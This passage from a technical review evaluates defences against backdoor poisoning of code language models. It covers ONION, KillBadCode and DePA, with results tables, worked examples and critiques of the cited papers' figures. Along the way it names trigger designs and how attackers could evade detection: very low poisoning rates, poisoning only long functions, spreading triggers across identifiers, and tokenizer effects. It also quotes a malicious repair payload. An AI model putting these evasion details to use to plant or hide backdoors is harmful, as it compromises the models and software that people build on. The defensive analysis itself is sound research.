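A trigger may not have the highest score in its snippet, even when it is a suffix such as `_rb`, which should be the easiest kind to find because deleting it restores the original name. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the ordinary token `hex` scored higher than `rb` in a single snippet, and `rb` came out ahead only when they added up each token's scores over all the snippets.

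### Results as a filter on training data

Li and colleagues report precision and recall for five kinds of trigger. With a poisoning rate of $\pi$, the FPR follows from

$$\text{FPR}=\text{recall}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For identifier renaming this gives $0.561\times(0.02/0.98)\times(0.979/0.021)$, or about 53%.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | FPR (calculated) |
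|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string such as "cf" | 2.8% | 72.0% | 51% |
| Identifier renaming | 2.1% | 56.1% | 53% |
| Constant unfolding | 2.2% | 58.2% | 53% |
| Dead code | 1.8% | 47.1% | 52% |
| Code written by a language model | 0.4% | 10.5% | 53% |

Flagging samples at random would give a precision of 2%, the same as the poisoning rate. ONION clearly beats that only for "cf", which a parser catches anyway. For renaming, it flags 56% of poisoned samples and 53% of clean ones. For dead code, it flags poisoned samples slightly less often than clean ones.

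The last row is the strangest because its recall is far below the FPR. This is probably because CodeGPT both generated these triggers and scored them. A model's own output tends to be predictable to it, so inserting these triggers can lower the perplexity of the whole snippet. More snippets then have a perplexity of 11 or below, where no token's score can exceed the threshold of 10. An attacker would not normally know which model the defender uses, so the test may exaggerate how well this trigger evades ONION.

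Sun and colleagues got worse results with a larger language model. They tested five triggers on each of four tasks:

| Task | Average FPR | Average recall | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69% | 25% | 23 h 15 min |
| Clone detection | 63% | 26% | 17 h 21 min |
| Code search | 80% | 43% | 43 h 18 min |
| Code repair | 74% | 32% | 31 h 26 min |

Recall was below the FPR in all 20 combinations. Recall was highest for the fixed suffix, averaging 42% over the four tasks, compared with about 28% for both kinds of dead code. This fits the explanation above, since deleting a suffix leaves a valid name, while deleting one token from a statement usually breaks it.

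The exact figures are hard to interpret, though. A poisoned function still contains nearly all its original tokens, so a rule that flags any snippet with a positive score should flag poisoned functions about as often as clean ones. Perhaps Sun and colleagues counted a poisoned sample as found only if ONION flagged part of the actual trigger. Changing the trigger in 1% of a dataset also leaves almost all the clean samples unchanged, so a detector that judges each snippet separately should have nearly the same FPR for every trigger. The FPRs calculated from Li and colleagues' results do stay between 51% and 53%, but those in Sun and colleagues' clone-detection test range from 34% for mixed suffixes to 82% for renamed variables. The results from Sun and colleagues are good evidence that this version of ONION is useless for screening, but weak evidence of exactly how bad it is.

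The running times are long because ONION computes a new perplexity for every token. With the smaller CodeGPT, Li and colleagues needed 4 hours and 23 minutes for the 46,680 samples of the code-repair dataset, or about a third of a second per sample. The larger CodeLlama-7B was no more accurate and took seven times as long on a dataset of the same size, though the hardware may have differed.

### Better results as a filter on inputs

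Yang and colleagues tested ONION on Python functions. They backdoored two models, one that describes what a function does and one that predicts its name. They compared fixed and grammar-based dead code with their own attack, AFRAIDOOR, which renames the variables in each function separately. It chooses names that push a small trial model towards the attacker's output, so different functions get different triggers.

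They first ranked the tokens of each function by deletion score and assumed that the defender knew the trigger's length. If the trigger had 12 tokens, they looked at the top 12 and counted how many belonged to it. With CodeGPT on the description task, the share was 41.6% for fixed dead code, 21.3% for grammar-based dead code and 13.2% for AFRAIDOOR. Picking tokens at random would find roughly 9% of a 12-token statement, given that the functions average about 125 tokens, so the ranking does contain some information about dead code. On the name-prediction task, the share for fixed dead code was only 15.8%. The other two CodeGPT figures are identical to those for the description task, down to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. (The paper's introduction credits ONION with detection rates of 91.30% and 89.00%, but these match the results of a different detector, spectral signatures.)

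Yang and colleagues then deleted the top $k$ tokens from each triggered input and checked whether the attack still worked. Deleting a single token stopped nearly all attacks with the fixed trigger. For grammar-based dead code, one deletion stopped 3.3% of attacks on the description task and 74.9% on the name-prediction task. Stopping more than 95% took five deletions on the first task and two on the second. Deleting up to five tokens made no significant difference to AFRAIDOOR, because its trigger is spread over several variables and much of it remains.

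These results are compatible with the poor ones on training data. An input filter can succeed by breaking one part of a trigger that the model has learned as a whole, even if it finds less than half of the trigger's tokens. It also does not need to identify which functions are poisoned. But the test counted only inputs that carried a trigger, so it does not show how much the same deletions would harm clean functions.

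ONION has also had some success on the English prompts of code generators. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested it on models that write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, after inserting triggers into every prompt of two benchmarks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time. ONION's best setting lowered the average to 11.90% on the benchmark with shorter prompts, beating the other existing defences, but paraphrasing the prompt worked better on the benchmark with longer prompts. The result depended heavily on prompt length and on how many words ONION removed, as the arithmetic for English would suggest. As a baseline, *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) applies ONION with CodeGPT to the instructions that customise a coding model.

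### A study in which ONION scored about 90%

*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) reports far better results for ONION on code. The paper's own detector, CodeGarrison, is a neural network trained on labelled clean and poisoned samples. Its inputs are embeddings, which are vectors that other models compute from the code. CodeGarrison's accuracy against four attacks ranged from 90.3% to 95.5%. ONION's was only slightly lower in the paper's results table, from 89.3% to 91.1%.

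The data differ from those in the other tests. Half of the 250,000 Java functions are poisoned, so accuracy here is not comparable with precision at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. The poisoned functions also share no trigger. Ghannoum and Ghafari produced them with four methods that alter each function separately, mostly by renaming identifiers, until an existing model changes its prediction. These samples are closer to adversarial examples (inputs that fool a model nobody has tampered with) than to the backdoors in the other tests. Some would be easy for any detector to find because one of the methods produces long or meaningless names.

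None of this explains why ONION did so well, since spreading the changes over several identifiers ought to make single deletions less effective. A second model in the test is a likelier explanation. Ghannoum and Ghafari fine-tuned CodeBERT on their main dataset as the "victim", then used CodeGPT to find and remove suspicious words from the code. If CodeBERT learned that dataset's labels, "clean" and "poisoned", it was already trained to detect poisoned code, and the 90% may mostly measure how well it does so. In a separate experiment, CodeGarrison reached 92.5% using CodeBERT's embeddings alone, which shows that a trained classifier can do well without perplexity scores.

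The paper also contradicts itself. Its summary of the same experiment gives ONION accuracies of 48.7%, 48.3%, 41.9% and 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on such a dataset. Li and colleagues' results for identifier renaming, a recall of 56% and an FPR of 53%, would give an accuracy of about 51% if half the samples were poisoned. The lower figures therefore agree with the earlier test and are probably the better measure of what ONION can do without a trained classifier.

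## Adding up the scores over the whole dataset: KillBadCode

ONION judges each snippet separately, so an ordinary token that happens to look odd in one function can outscore the trigger. But a trigger must recur across the dataset for the model to learn it, while most ordinary tokens look odd only occasionally. KillBadCode therefore scores tokens by deletion, much as ONION does, but adds up each token's scores over all the snippets before deciding which tokens to suspect.

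### The algorithm

The procedure that Sun and colleagues describe has eight steps:

1. Train a 4-gram model on a small amount of clean code in the same programming language. This took between 1 and 14 seconds in their main tests.
2. Split every suspect snippet into tokens, using the tokenizer of CodeLlama.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of a snippet under the 4-gram model.
4. Delete one token, compute the cross-entropy of the rest, and put the token back. Repeat this for every token in the snippet.
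5. Ignore deletions that raised the cross-entropy. For the others, record the size of the fall, which is the deletion score.
6. After processing all the snippets, add up the recorded scores of identical tokens.
7. Sort the tokens by their totals and treat the top ten as trigger tokens.
8. Discard every sample that contains at least one of those ten.

In symbols, the total for a token $t$ is

$$S(t)=\sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\,s_i=t}\max\bigl(0,\;H(s)-H(s_{-i})\bigr)$$

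where $s$ runs over the snippets, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of a snippet, $s_{-i}$ is the snippet without that token, and $H$ is cross-entropy in bits per token. The code in step 1 has to be clean, because a model trained on code that contains the trigger learns to expect it. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned just 0.5% of that code, recall fell from 100% to 0.11%.

KillBadCode always picks ten tokens, whether the dataset contains one trigger, five or none, because it has no threshold on the score. Sun and colleagues chose ten after trying values from 5 to 25. Recall stopped improving at ten, and larger values only raised the false positive rate (FPR).

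KillBadCode also differs from ONION in measuring the fall in cross-entropy instead of perplexity. This probably helps when the scores are added up. A fall of 0.1 bits lowers perplexity from 8 to about 7.5 for a predictable snippet, but from 64 to about 59.7 for an unpredictable one. If KillBadCode added up perplexities, the second snippet would count roughly eight times as much as the first, and a few unpredictable files could decide the ranking.

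### Why the whole sample has to go

Deleting only the trigger would leave the attacker's chosen output in the dataset, such as the false label in the `getConnection` example. In the code-repair tests, that output was `void evil() { System.exit(2333); }`, a small program that shuts down the software that runs it. Without the trigger, the sample would still present this program as the correct repair for ordinary buggy code.

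The argument is weaker for code search, where the description of a poisoned snippet is still accurate, so removing the suffix `_rb` would restore a good training pair. Sun and colleagues discard these samples too. One practical reason to discard them is that the defender can't tell planted tokens from natural ones, and deleting a natural one, such as the `rb` in `open(path, "rb")`, would damage clean code.

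Step 8 also doesn't check whether the token looked odd in that particular sample. Once `rb` is on the list, KillBadCode discards both the poisoned functions that contain it and the clean ones that use it normally. The FPR is therefore the share of clean samples that contain any of the ten tokens.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how `hex` can rank above `rb` in one snippet, as in the example from Sun and colleagues, and still rank below it in the total.

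Suppose an attacker adds the suffix `_rb` to one name in each of 100 functions, in a dataset of 10,000. One poisoned function has 101 tokens and a cross-entropy of 4 bits per token. It also contains `hex` in an unusual place. Deleting `hex` saves 24 bits in total, and deleting `rb` saves 14. By the earlier formula $(d-H)/(N-1)$, the deletion scores are

$$\texttt{hex}:\ \frac{24-4}{100}=0.20\qquad\qquad \texttt{rb}:\ \frac{14-4}{100}=0.10$$

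A detector that looked only at this function would rank `hex` as the most suspicious token. But most other uses of `hex` are ordinary calls such as `hex(value)`, where deleting the name makes the code harder to predict and adds nothing to the total. The suffix `rb` looks out of place almost everywhere the attacker put it. The table also includes `data`, a common variable name.

| Token | Score in this function | Occurrences in the dataset | Average gain per occurrence | Total |
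|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hex` | 0.20 | 60 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| `rb` | 0.10 | 100 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| `data` | does not occur | 6,000 | 0.002 | 12.0 |

In the average gain, a deletion that raised the cross-entropy counts as zero. The total is then the number of occurrences times the average gain, and the total for `rb` is five times the total for `hex`.

However, `data` scores higher than `rb`. Deleting `data` rarely makes the code more predictable, but the name occurs so often that the small gains add up. KillBadCode still finds the trigger, because `rb` is in the top ten, but it also discards a lot of clean code. If 2,500 of the 9,900 clean functions contain `data`, KillBadCode discards all of them, and the FPR is at least 25%.

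Low poisoning rates cause the opposite problem. If the attacker poisons 10 functions instead of 100, the total for `rb` falls to 0.9, below the total for `hex`. To stay on the list, the trigger must exceed the tenth-highest total among the clean tokens. If that total is 3.6, `rb` needs more than 40 occurrences at 0.09 each, so an attacker who poisons less than 0.4% of this dataset escapes detection.

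Dataset size has little effect on this limit. Doubling the dataset at the same poisoning rate roughly doubles the totals for both trigger and clean tokens, so the ranking stays the same. The length of the poisoned functions matters more. In a function of 1,001 tokens with the same cross-entropy, deleting `rb` would still save 14 bits, but the score would be 0.01 instead of 0.10. An attacker could exploit this by poisoning only long functions, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

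They do publish one ranking of average token scores. The suffix `rb` scores highest at 0.0490, followed by `L` at 0.0039, while `name` scores 0.0012. If these are averages per occurrence, `name` would need to occur about 40 times as often as `rb` to match its total. If 1% of snippets are poisoned, with one suffix each, that is an average of 0.4 occurrences of `name` per snippet, which isn't unusual for such a name.

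### Results on four datasets

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on the training sets of four tasks: Devign for defect detection (21,854 C functions), BigCloneBench for clone detection (90,102 samples in Java), CodeSearchNet for code search (251,820 in Python) and Bugs2Fix for code repair (46,680 in Java). They poisoned 1% of each with one of five triggers, which makes 20 combinations. Recall was 100% in all of them. The FPRs were:

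| Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suffix | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| Mixed suffixes | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| Grammar-based dead code | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| Renamed identifier | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |
| **Running time** | 20 min | 21 min | 43 min | 5 min |

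The paper's abstract gives an average FPR of 8.30%, but these 20 values average about 6.8%. The 0.53% may be a misprint for 1.53%, because three runs of the same test with different clean code gave FPRs between 1.49% and 1.57%.

The low FPRs for fixed triggers show that no very common token, such as a bracket or `if`, reached the top ten, which had seemed possible from the worked example. If one had, KillBadCode would have discarded most of the clean data. Deleting such a token usually breaks a familiar pattern, so its many occurrences produce few gains.

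Renamed identifiers have the highest FPR in every task. Sun and colleagues don't explain why, but the cause is probably the tokenizer, which splits names like `ret_val_` and `testo_init` into pieces. Some of these pieces, such as `ret`, `val`, `test` and `init`, are common in clean code. If one of them is among the ten suspected tokens, KillBadCode also removes every clean sample that contains it. The suffix `rb` is much rarer, so flagging it removes fewer clean samples.

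KillBadCode was also faster than ONION, which uses a much larger model and took between 17 and 43 hours on the same datasets. A 4-gram model only looks up counts, and a deletion changes the context of just the next three tokens, so a program can update the cross-entropy without reprocessing the whole snippet. The running time depends on the length of the snippets as well as their number, which may be why Devign took four times as long as Bugs2Fix even though it has fewer than half as many samples.

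Two other detectors in the comparison, activation clustering and spectral signatures, first train a model on the suspect data and then look for samples with unusual internal representations. Activation clustering had an average recall per task of 17% to 55%, and spectral signatures 1% to 26%. These low figures may partly reflect how the detectors were set up. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had earlier adapted spectral signatures to code by using ten directions in the representation space instead of one. At a poisoning rate of 1%, their version found more than 99% of the poisoned Python functions for both kinds of dead code. But it depended heavily on the choice of representation, and on Java it found only 3.9% of the samples with grammar-based triggers.

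The poisoning rate in the main test is unclear, because the published precision figures fit a dataset that is about half poisoned. Sun and colleagues may have picked the ten tokens using data with 1% poison and then counted errors on a balanced sample. If the data they searched for tokens was also half poisoned, the trigger's total would have been about 50 times as large as at 1%, which would have made the task much easier.

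### How little poison it can find

A separate test varies the poisoning rate directly, using the fixed suffix on the code-repair data. Recall was 100% at every rate.

| Poisoning rate | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1.25% | 1.53% | 1.63% | 1.80% | 2.35% | 6.25% |

The rise in FPR may come from tokens near the trigger. In the earlier example with `buf_rb`, deleting `buf` also lowered the average slightly, because it removed part of an unfamiliar sequence. When half the dataset carries the suffix, there are enough of these small drops to push ordinary name pieces into the top ten.

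Sun and colleagues also ran KillBadCode on parts of the code-repair dataset, from 1,000 snippets up to the full set. Recall stayed at 100%, and the FPR stayed between 1.26% and 1.93%. If 1% of the snippets were poisoned here as well, the smallest test contained only ten poisoned samples. These results agree with the argument that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned samples.

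None of the KillBadCode tests uses a poisoning rate below 1%, although Lee and colleagues planted working backdoors with 0.1%. The test with mixed suffixes gives some indirect evidence about lower rates. Five suffixes share 1% of the dataset, so each occurs in about 0.2% of the samples, or 44 functions in Devign. KillBadCode can reach a recall of 100% only if it flags all five suffixes, or if every sample with an unflagged suffix happens to contain another flagged token. The second is unlikely with an FPR of 5.18%, so KillBadCode would probably have flagged a single suffix at 0.2% in that test.

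KillBadCode performed less well in an outside test. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) studies systems that search a collection of code snippets and pass the results to a code-writing model. The researchers inserted poisoned snippets into a collection of about 22,000 Python functions and screened it with KillBadCode. With ten poisoned snippets, less than 0.05% of the collection, KillBadCode could not effectively detect any of the triggers.

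They then added more poisoned snippets, until the older attacks worked about as well as a new attack the paper proposes. KillBadCode's recall for both dead code and suffixes was 100% when the attacker's target word was "file" or "get", but 68.89% when it was "given". The percentages reported for KillBadCode and the other detectors are consistent with 45 poisoned snippets for "given" (about 0.2% of the collection) and 323 for each of the other words (about 1.4%).

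If KillBadCode had flagged a fixed trigger in the "given" test, it would have discarded every snippet that contained it, and recall would have been 100%. Recall was 31 out of 45, which suggests that KillBadCode missed the trigger and discarded those 31 snippets because they contained ordinary tokens it had flagged. The identical figures for two very different triggers also suggest this, although according to the paper, KillBadCode consistently flags the older attacks' triggers. The paper reports no FPR, but if KillBadCode removed two-thirds of the poisoned snippets because of ordinary tokens, it probably removed many clean ones too.

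KillBadCode seems to have found suffixes at 0.2% in Devign and missed one at the same rate in the Python collection. The two tests differ in programming language, in the triggers and in the surrounding code, all of which affect the totals. If the Devign data was more heavily poisoned than stated, that would also explain the difference. Either way, 100% recall at 1% poisoning can't safely be assumed to hold for an attack with a fifth or a tenth as much poison.

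The outside researchers also ran KillBadCode on an unpoisoned dataset. It flagged exactly the same tokens as in the dataset poisoned with their new attack, whose triggers it had missed. Step 7 always returns ten tokens, even for clean data, so flagged tokens are not evidence that a dataset has been poisoned.

### Models trained on the cleaned data

To test whether cleaning removed the backdoor, Sun and colleagues trained CodeBERT on clean, poisoned and cleaned versions of each dataset. For defect detection they also trained StarCoder-1B, a larger model with about a billion parameters. The table gives averages over the five triggers. F1 combines precision and recall, and BLEU measures how closely generated code matches the correct answer.

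| Model and task | Normal performance: clean / poisoned / cleaned data | Attack success rate: clean / poisoned / cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, defect detection (accuracy) | 63.50% / 61.90% / 61.65% | 30.82% / 99.24% / 33.53% |
| StarCoder-1B, defect detection (accuracy) | 61.97% / 61.59% / 61.26% | 57.79% / 98.14% / 57.36% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection (F1) | 98.71% / 98.20% / 97.93% | 1.61% / 100% / 4.00% |
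| CodeBERT, code repair (BLEU) | 78.42 / 77.63 / 77.36 | 0% / 100% / 3.82% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell close to the level of a clean model in every case, including StarCoder, whose clean baseline is already high. Discarding clean samples did little harm to normal performance. Even when KillBadCode discarded 23% of the clean functions, on Devign with renamed identifiers, CodeBERT's accuracy fell only from 62.79% before cleaning to 61.96% after.

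In code search, the poisoned model placed snippets with the trigger 5.03% of the way down the results on average. After cleaning, they averaged 55.34%, further down than with a clean model (47.22%). For `rb`, one reason may be that KillBadCode also discards genuine samples that open files in `"rb"` mode, which weakens the natural link between the token and the word "file". This can't be the full explanation, since snippets with dead code also ranked lower than with a clean model. Cleaning the data barely changed search quality for ordinary queries.

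The code-repair figures don't fit a recall of 100%. A model trained without `evil()` has practically no chance of reproducing it exactly, and the clean model never did. But after KillBadCode had supposedly removed every poisoned sample, the attack using mixed suffixes still succeeded on 15.18% of inputs, and the one using grammar-based dead code succeeded on 3.19%.

Some poisoned samples must have survived in the data used to train these models. The published recall may be rounded, or the models may come from a different run of the detector. It wouldn't take many of the roughly 467 poisoned samples in the dataset at a 1% poisoning rate, since Lee and colleagues needed only 21 for a backdoor in another task. Measuring the ASR after cleaning is therefore a useful check on recall, particularly in code repair, where a clean model's ASR is zero.

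### Why single deletions can catch a whole statement

The results for grammar-based dead code are surprising. KillBadCode deletes one token at a time, as ONION does, and every token of the trigger `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");` had a negative score under ONION, so adding up the scores over a dataset shouldn't give a positive total.

Sun and colleagues don't address this or list the ten tokens that KillBadCode flagged for these triggers, so any explanation is an inference. But the flagged tokens must have included parts of the trigger. On Devign, where the FPR was 14.88%, unrelated tokens alone would have caught only about 15% of the poisoned functions, and KillBadCode caught all of them.

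The likeliest candidates are the tokens that recur from one statement to the next. The grammar picks each part independently, with equal probabilities for most choices, so their frequencies are easy to estimate:

| Part of the statement | Choices | Share of poisoned samples with a given choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | `if` or `while` | about 1/2 |
| Function in the condition | `sin`, `cos`, `exp`, `sqrt` or `random` | about 1/5 |
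| Action | print a message or raise an exception | about 1/2 |
| Message | about a dozen words, or random letters | less than 1/10 |

Each function name therefore occurs about as often as one of the five mixed suffixes, which KillBadCode also caught. KillBadCode can discard every poisoned sample by flagging either the five function names or the two words for printing and raising an exception, without recognising the rest of the statement.

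These tokens still need positive scores in some samples. Step 5 of KillBadCode ignores deletions that raise the cross-entropy, so the samples in which a token looks normal don't cancel those in which it looks odd. Suppose `exp` occurs in 44 poisoned functions, and deleting it raises the cross-entropy by 0.02 bits in 30 of them and lowers it by 0.04 bits in the other 14. The plain sum of the scores is $14\times0.04-30\times0.02=-0.04$, so `exp` would not look suspicious. KillBadCode adds only the 14 positive scores, for a total of 0.56. In clean code, a function that rarely calls `exp` elsewhere adds few positive scores by comparison.

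The 4-gram model probably also matters, since ONION used CodeLlama in the main comparison. A large model can recognise `exp(0.94) >= 11` as well-formed C even if that comparison wasn't in its training data, so deleting a token breaks a pattern the model has learned. For a 4-gram model trained on a few thousand snippets, most of the sequences in the statement may be missing from the training data. Deleting `exp` then replaces one unfamiliar sequence with another and removes a rare token, which can lower the average.

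Comparing the two kinds of dead code supports the idea that KillBadCode relies on a few shared tokens. The FPR on Devign was 3.03% for the fixed statement and 14.88% for the grammar-based ones. Flagging the rarest token in the fixed statement is enough to catch every poisoned sample, but the detector needs several tokens to cover all the samples made with a grammar, and some of those tokens also occur in ordinary code.

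Repetition alone is not enough to identify a trigger. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried to separate poisoned from clean functions using only the tokens each one contained, without a language model trained on clean code. Their outlier scores did not distinguish the two groups, even when 5% of the samples contained a fixed trigger. KillBadCode has such a model, so it can give more weight to tokens that are out of place than to tokens that are merely frequent. Running it once with the negative scores included and once with a larger reference model, and printing the ten tokens each time, would show how much each choice contributes.

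## Choosing the reference model, the tokenizer and the clean code

KillBadCode measures how predictable code is using a 4-gram model trained on only a small sample of clean code, although far stronger code models are free to download. The main argument for this choice is a test in which two neural models did much worse. The test has several weaknesses, and the tokenizer and the clean code matter at least as much as the model.

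### The 4-gram model against two neural models

Sun and colleagues ran KillBadCode on Devign, poisoned with a BadCode suffix, using three different reference models:

| Reference model | FPR | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 3.81% | 100% | 20 min |
| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6 h 33 min |
| CodeLlama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 h 18 min |

The two neural models seem to have failed in different ways. The 4-gram model's figures match the main results for the fixed suffix `rb`. Every poisoned function contains that suffix, so flagging it would have given a recall of 100%. With CodeBERT, KillBadCode must have missed the trigger and flagged ordinary tokens, which occur about as often in poisoned functions as in clean ones.

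With CodeLlama, KillBadCode probably found the trigger. It discarded every poisoned function and 93% of the clean ones. If all ten suspect tokens had been ordinary, it should have kept about 7% of the poisoned functions too. The list most likely contained the trigger, `rb`, along with some very common tokens that made KillBadCode discard nearly the whole dataset.

Sun and colleagues explain the difference by how much context each model uses. A 4-gram model uses so little context that a suffix absent from its training code badly disrupts its predictions. CodeBERT and CodeLlama are transformers, a type of neural network that can use the whole snippet, so one odd token affects their predictions less. The average token scores in the paper fit this account. Under the 4-gram model, `rb` scores 0.0490, far above any other token. Under CodeBERT, it scores only 0.0009 and ranks fifth, behind `Context`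 (0.0038), `Map`, `True` and `oid`.

The effect of context is easiest to see when an altered name occurs several times. Suppose a function contains `buf_rb` three times, far apart, and an unexpected suffix has a surprisal of 12 bits. A 4-gram model uses only the previous three tokens as context, so it assigns 12 bits to each suffix, and deleting one lowers the total by about 12 bits. A transformer can copy the name from earlier in the function, so it might assign 12 bits to the first suffix and 1 bit to each of the others, for a total of 14. If the detector deletes the first suffix, the surprisal of the second rises to 12 bits, and the total only falls to 13. This 1-bit drop is smaller than the average surprisal of a token, so the suffix doesn't get a positive score.

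### What the comparison leaves open

The explanation is plausible, but the models differed in training data as well as size. The 4-gram model was trained on a small set of clean snippets, while CodeBERT and CodeLlama were trained on large collections of public code. C programmers often use `rb` as an abbreviation for "ring buffer" or "red-black tree", so it probably appears many times in CodeLlama's training data. CodeBERT has a different disadvantage, because its training data covers six languages but not C, the language of Devign.

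Perplexity also means something different for CodeBERT. An n-gram model or CodeLlama predicts each token from the tokens before it, whereas CodeBERT predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Khanfir and colleagues point out that such a model doesn't provide an ordinary cross-entropy, so they hid one token at a time and used the model's confidence in its best guess. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they obtained a perplexity from CodeBERT. If they left the tokens visible while scoring them, almost every token would have looked easy to predict, including `rb`.

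The token scores may not come from Devign, because several of the listed tokens, such as `getInstance` and `LinearLayout`, are typical of Java and Android code.

In a different task, CodeBERT did about as well as 4-gram models. Khanfir and colleagues ranked lines of Java code by how unpredictable they were, to see whether buggy lines ranked near the top. Across 2,253 buggy versions of 40 projects, CodeBERT was slightly better at ranking the first buggy line high, and the better of two 4-gram models was slightly better at ranking all the buggy lines high. The 4-gram models had the advantage of training on the same project, while CodeBERT had far more training data. Khanfir and colleagues therefore say they can't tell from this test which model is best, and the KillBadCode comparison calls for the same caution.

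An independent test gives clearer evidence about the effect of model size. In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) added dead code to 5% of the samples in four sets of Python programming problems. They ran ONION with CodeGPT (124 million parameters) and with CodeLlama-7B. They also tested their own method, DePA, which uses CodeLlama but deletes whole lines. It flags a line if deleting it lowers the snippet's perplexity by an unusually large amount compared with deleting the other lines.

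| Method | Unit deleted | AUROC | F1 | Accuracy in locating dead code | Samples per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION with CodeGPT | token | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 54 |
| ONION with CodeLlama | token | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 4 |
| DePA with CodeLlama | line | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 88 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For F1, the baseline is a detector that flags every sample. When 5% of the samples are poisoned, this detector has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%, which gives an F1 of 0.095, and ONION with CodeGPT scored no higher.

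The larger model therefore improved detection slightly, contrary to what the KillBadCode comparison might suggest, but it was worse at locating the dead code. With the same model, switching from tokens to lines improved detection much more, and it was also faster because a snippet has far fewer lines than tokens. DePA is still imprecise. If it found every poisoned sample, an F1 of 0.28 would mean that it also flagged about 27% of the clean ones.

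More recent studies don't settle the question, because none of them measures surprise with a code model released in 2025 or 2026. CodeLlama dates from 2023, Ghannoum and Ghafari used CodeGPT in 2025, and Chen and colleagues ran KillBadCode with its original n-gram settings in June 2026. A fair test would train models of several sizes on the same clean code, with the same tokenizer, and use each in KillBadCode. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports using a 4-gram model in KillBadCode because it is fast and has worked, but doesn't show that larger models must do worse.

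### How the tokenizer can hide a trigger

KillBadCode adds up the scores of identical tokens, so its totals depend on how the tokenizer splits names. Suppose an attacker adds `_rb` to 100 different names, such as `buf_rb`, `path_rb` and `get_credential_rb`, each in a separate function. A tokenizer that splits off the suffix produces the token `rb` 100 times, and with the average gain of 0.09 from the earlier worked example, that token's total is 9.0. A tokenizer that keeps names whole produces 100 different tokens, each totaling about 0.09, which is far too low for the top ten.

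The gain per occurrence would probably shrink as well, because deleting the whole name from `size(buf_rb)` leaves `size()`, a call with its argument missing, whereas deleting only `rb` leaves almost the original line.

Sun and colleagues replaced CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's on Devign, and average recall fell from 100% to 8.37%. For each of the five triggers, recall was lower than the FPR, which stayed between 12.14% and 15.83%. KillBadCode seems to have flagged nearly the same ordinary tokens every time and no part of any trigger.

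This result is another reason to doubt the comparison of models. CodeBERT only works on text split by its own tokenizer, so the CodeBERT test presumably used that tokenizer, which ruins KillBadCode even with a 4-gram model.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to CodeBERT's coarser tokenizer, which splits code into larger pieces and can hide a short trigger inside a longer token. That could explain the result for suffixes, but not the recall of only 8.31% for fixed dead code. The line `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` is the same in every poisoned function, so any consistent tokenizer should produce nearly the same tokens each time, and their scores should still add up.

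Another possible cause is a mismatch between the model and the tokenizer. If the 4-gram model had been trained on CodeLlama's tokens and then used to score CodeBERT's, many ordinary tokens would have been unknown to it, and some of them could have filled the top ten. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model after changing the tokenizer. Anyone who reimplements KillBadCode should use the same tokenizer for training and scoring.

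The high FPRs for renamed identifiers suggest that smaller tokens aren't always better. A tokenizer that split code into single letters would be useless, because `r` and `b` occur in almost every function.

Keeping names whole helped ONION slightly. When Tsai and colleagues replaced the models' own tokenizers with one that follows Python's grammar and never splits a name, the accuracy in locating dead code rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with CodeGPT and from 0.20 to 0.31 with CodeLlama. Detection didn't improve, and with CodeLlama the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58. ONION doesn't add up scores over a dataset, so it isn't harmed when the same suffix ends up in 100 different tokens. But it still needs something to delete, and *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that ONION could not filter an input that it treated as a single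 token.

### Context length and number of suspects

Sun and colleagues tried values of $n$ from 2 to 6. Recall rose and then levelled off as $n$ increased, while the false positive rate (FPR) fluctuated. They chose $n=4$, which gave the highest recall and the lowest FPR. This agrees with Hindle and colleagues' finding that longer contexts add little.

The small size of the clean sample is another reason to stop there. If it has 2,000 snippets of 150 tokens each, the model learns from only 300,000 tokens. Most sequences of five or six tokens in the suspect code won't appear in that sample, so the model has to fall back on shorter ones. With $n=2$, though, an odd token affects the prediction of only one token after it, which leaves less evidence for detecting it.

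The number of suspected tokens, $k$, has to be large enough to include every different trigger, even when some ordinary tokens also score highly. If an attack mixes five suffixes, the usual $k=10$ leaves room for five ordinary tokens. With $k=5$, a single ordinary token in the list would push out a suffix, and KillBadCode could then miss about a fifth of the poisoned samples. If an attack used more than ten suffixes, $k=10$ would be too small even if every suspected token were a trigger.

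Yuan and colleagues recommend running DetBadCode with a 4-gram model, ten candidate tokens, CodeLlama's tokenizer and a threshold for how unevenly a token is spread over the labels. They could choose these values by comparing recall because they had planted the triggers themselves. A defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so they can't tune the settings this way. A partial substitute is to plant a few harmless test triggers in a copy of the dataset and check whether the detector finds them.

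### How much clean code, and from where

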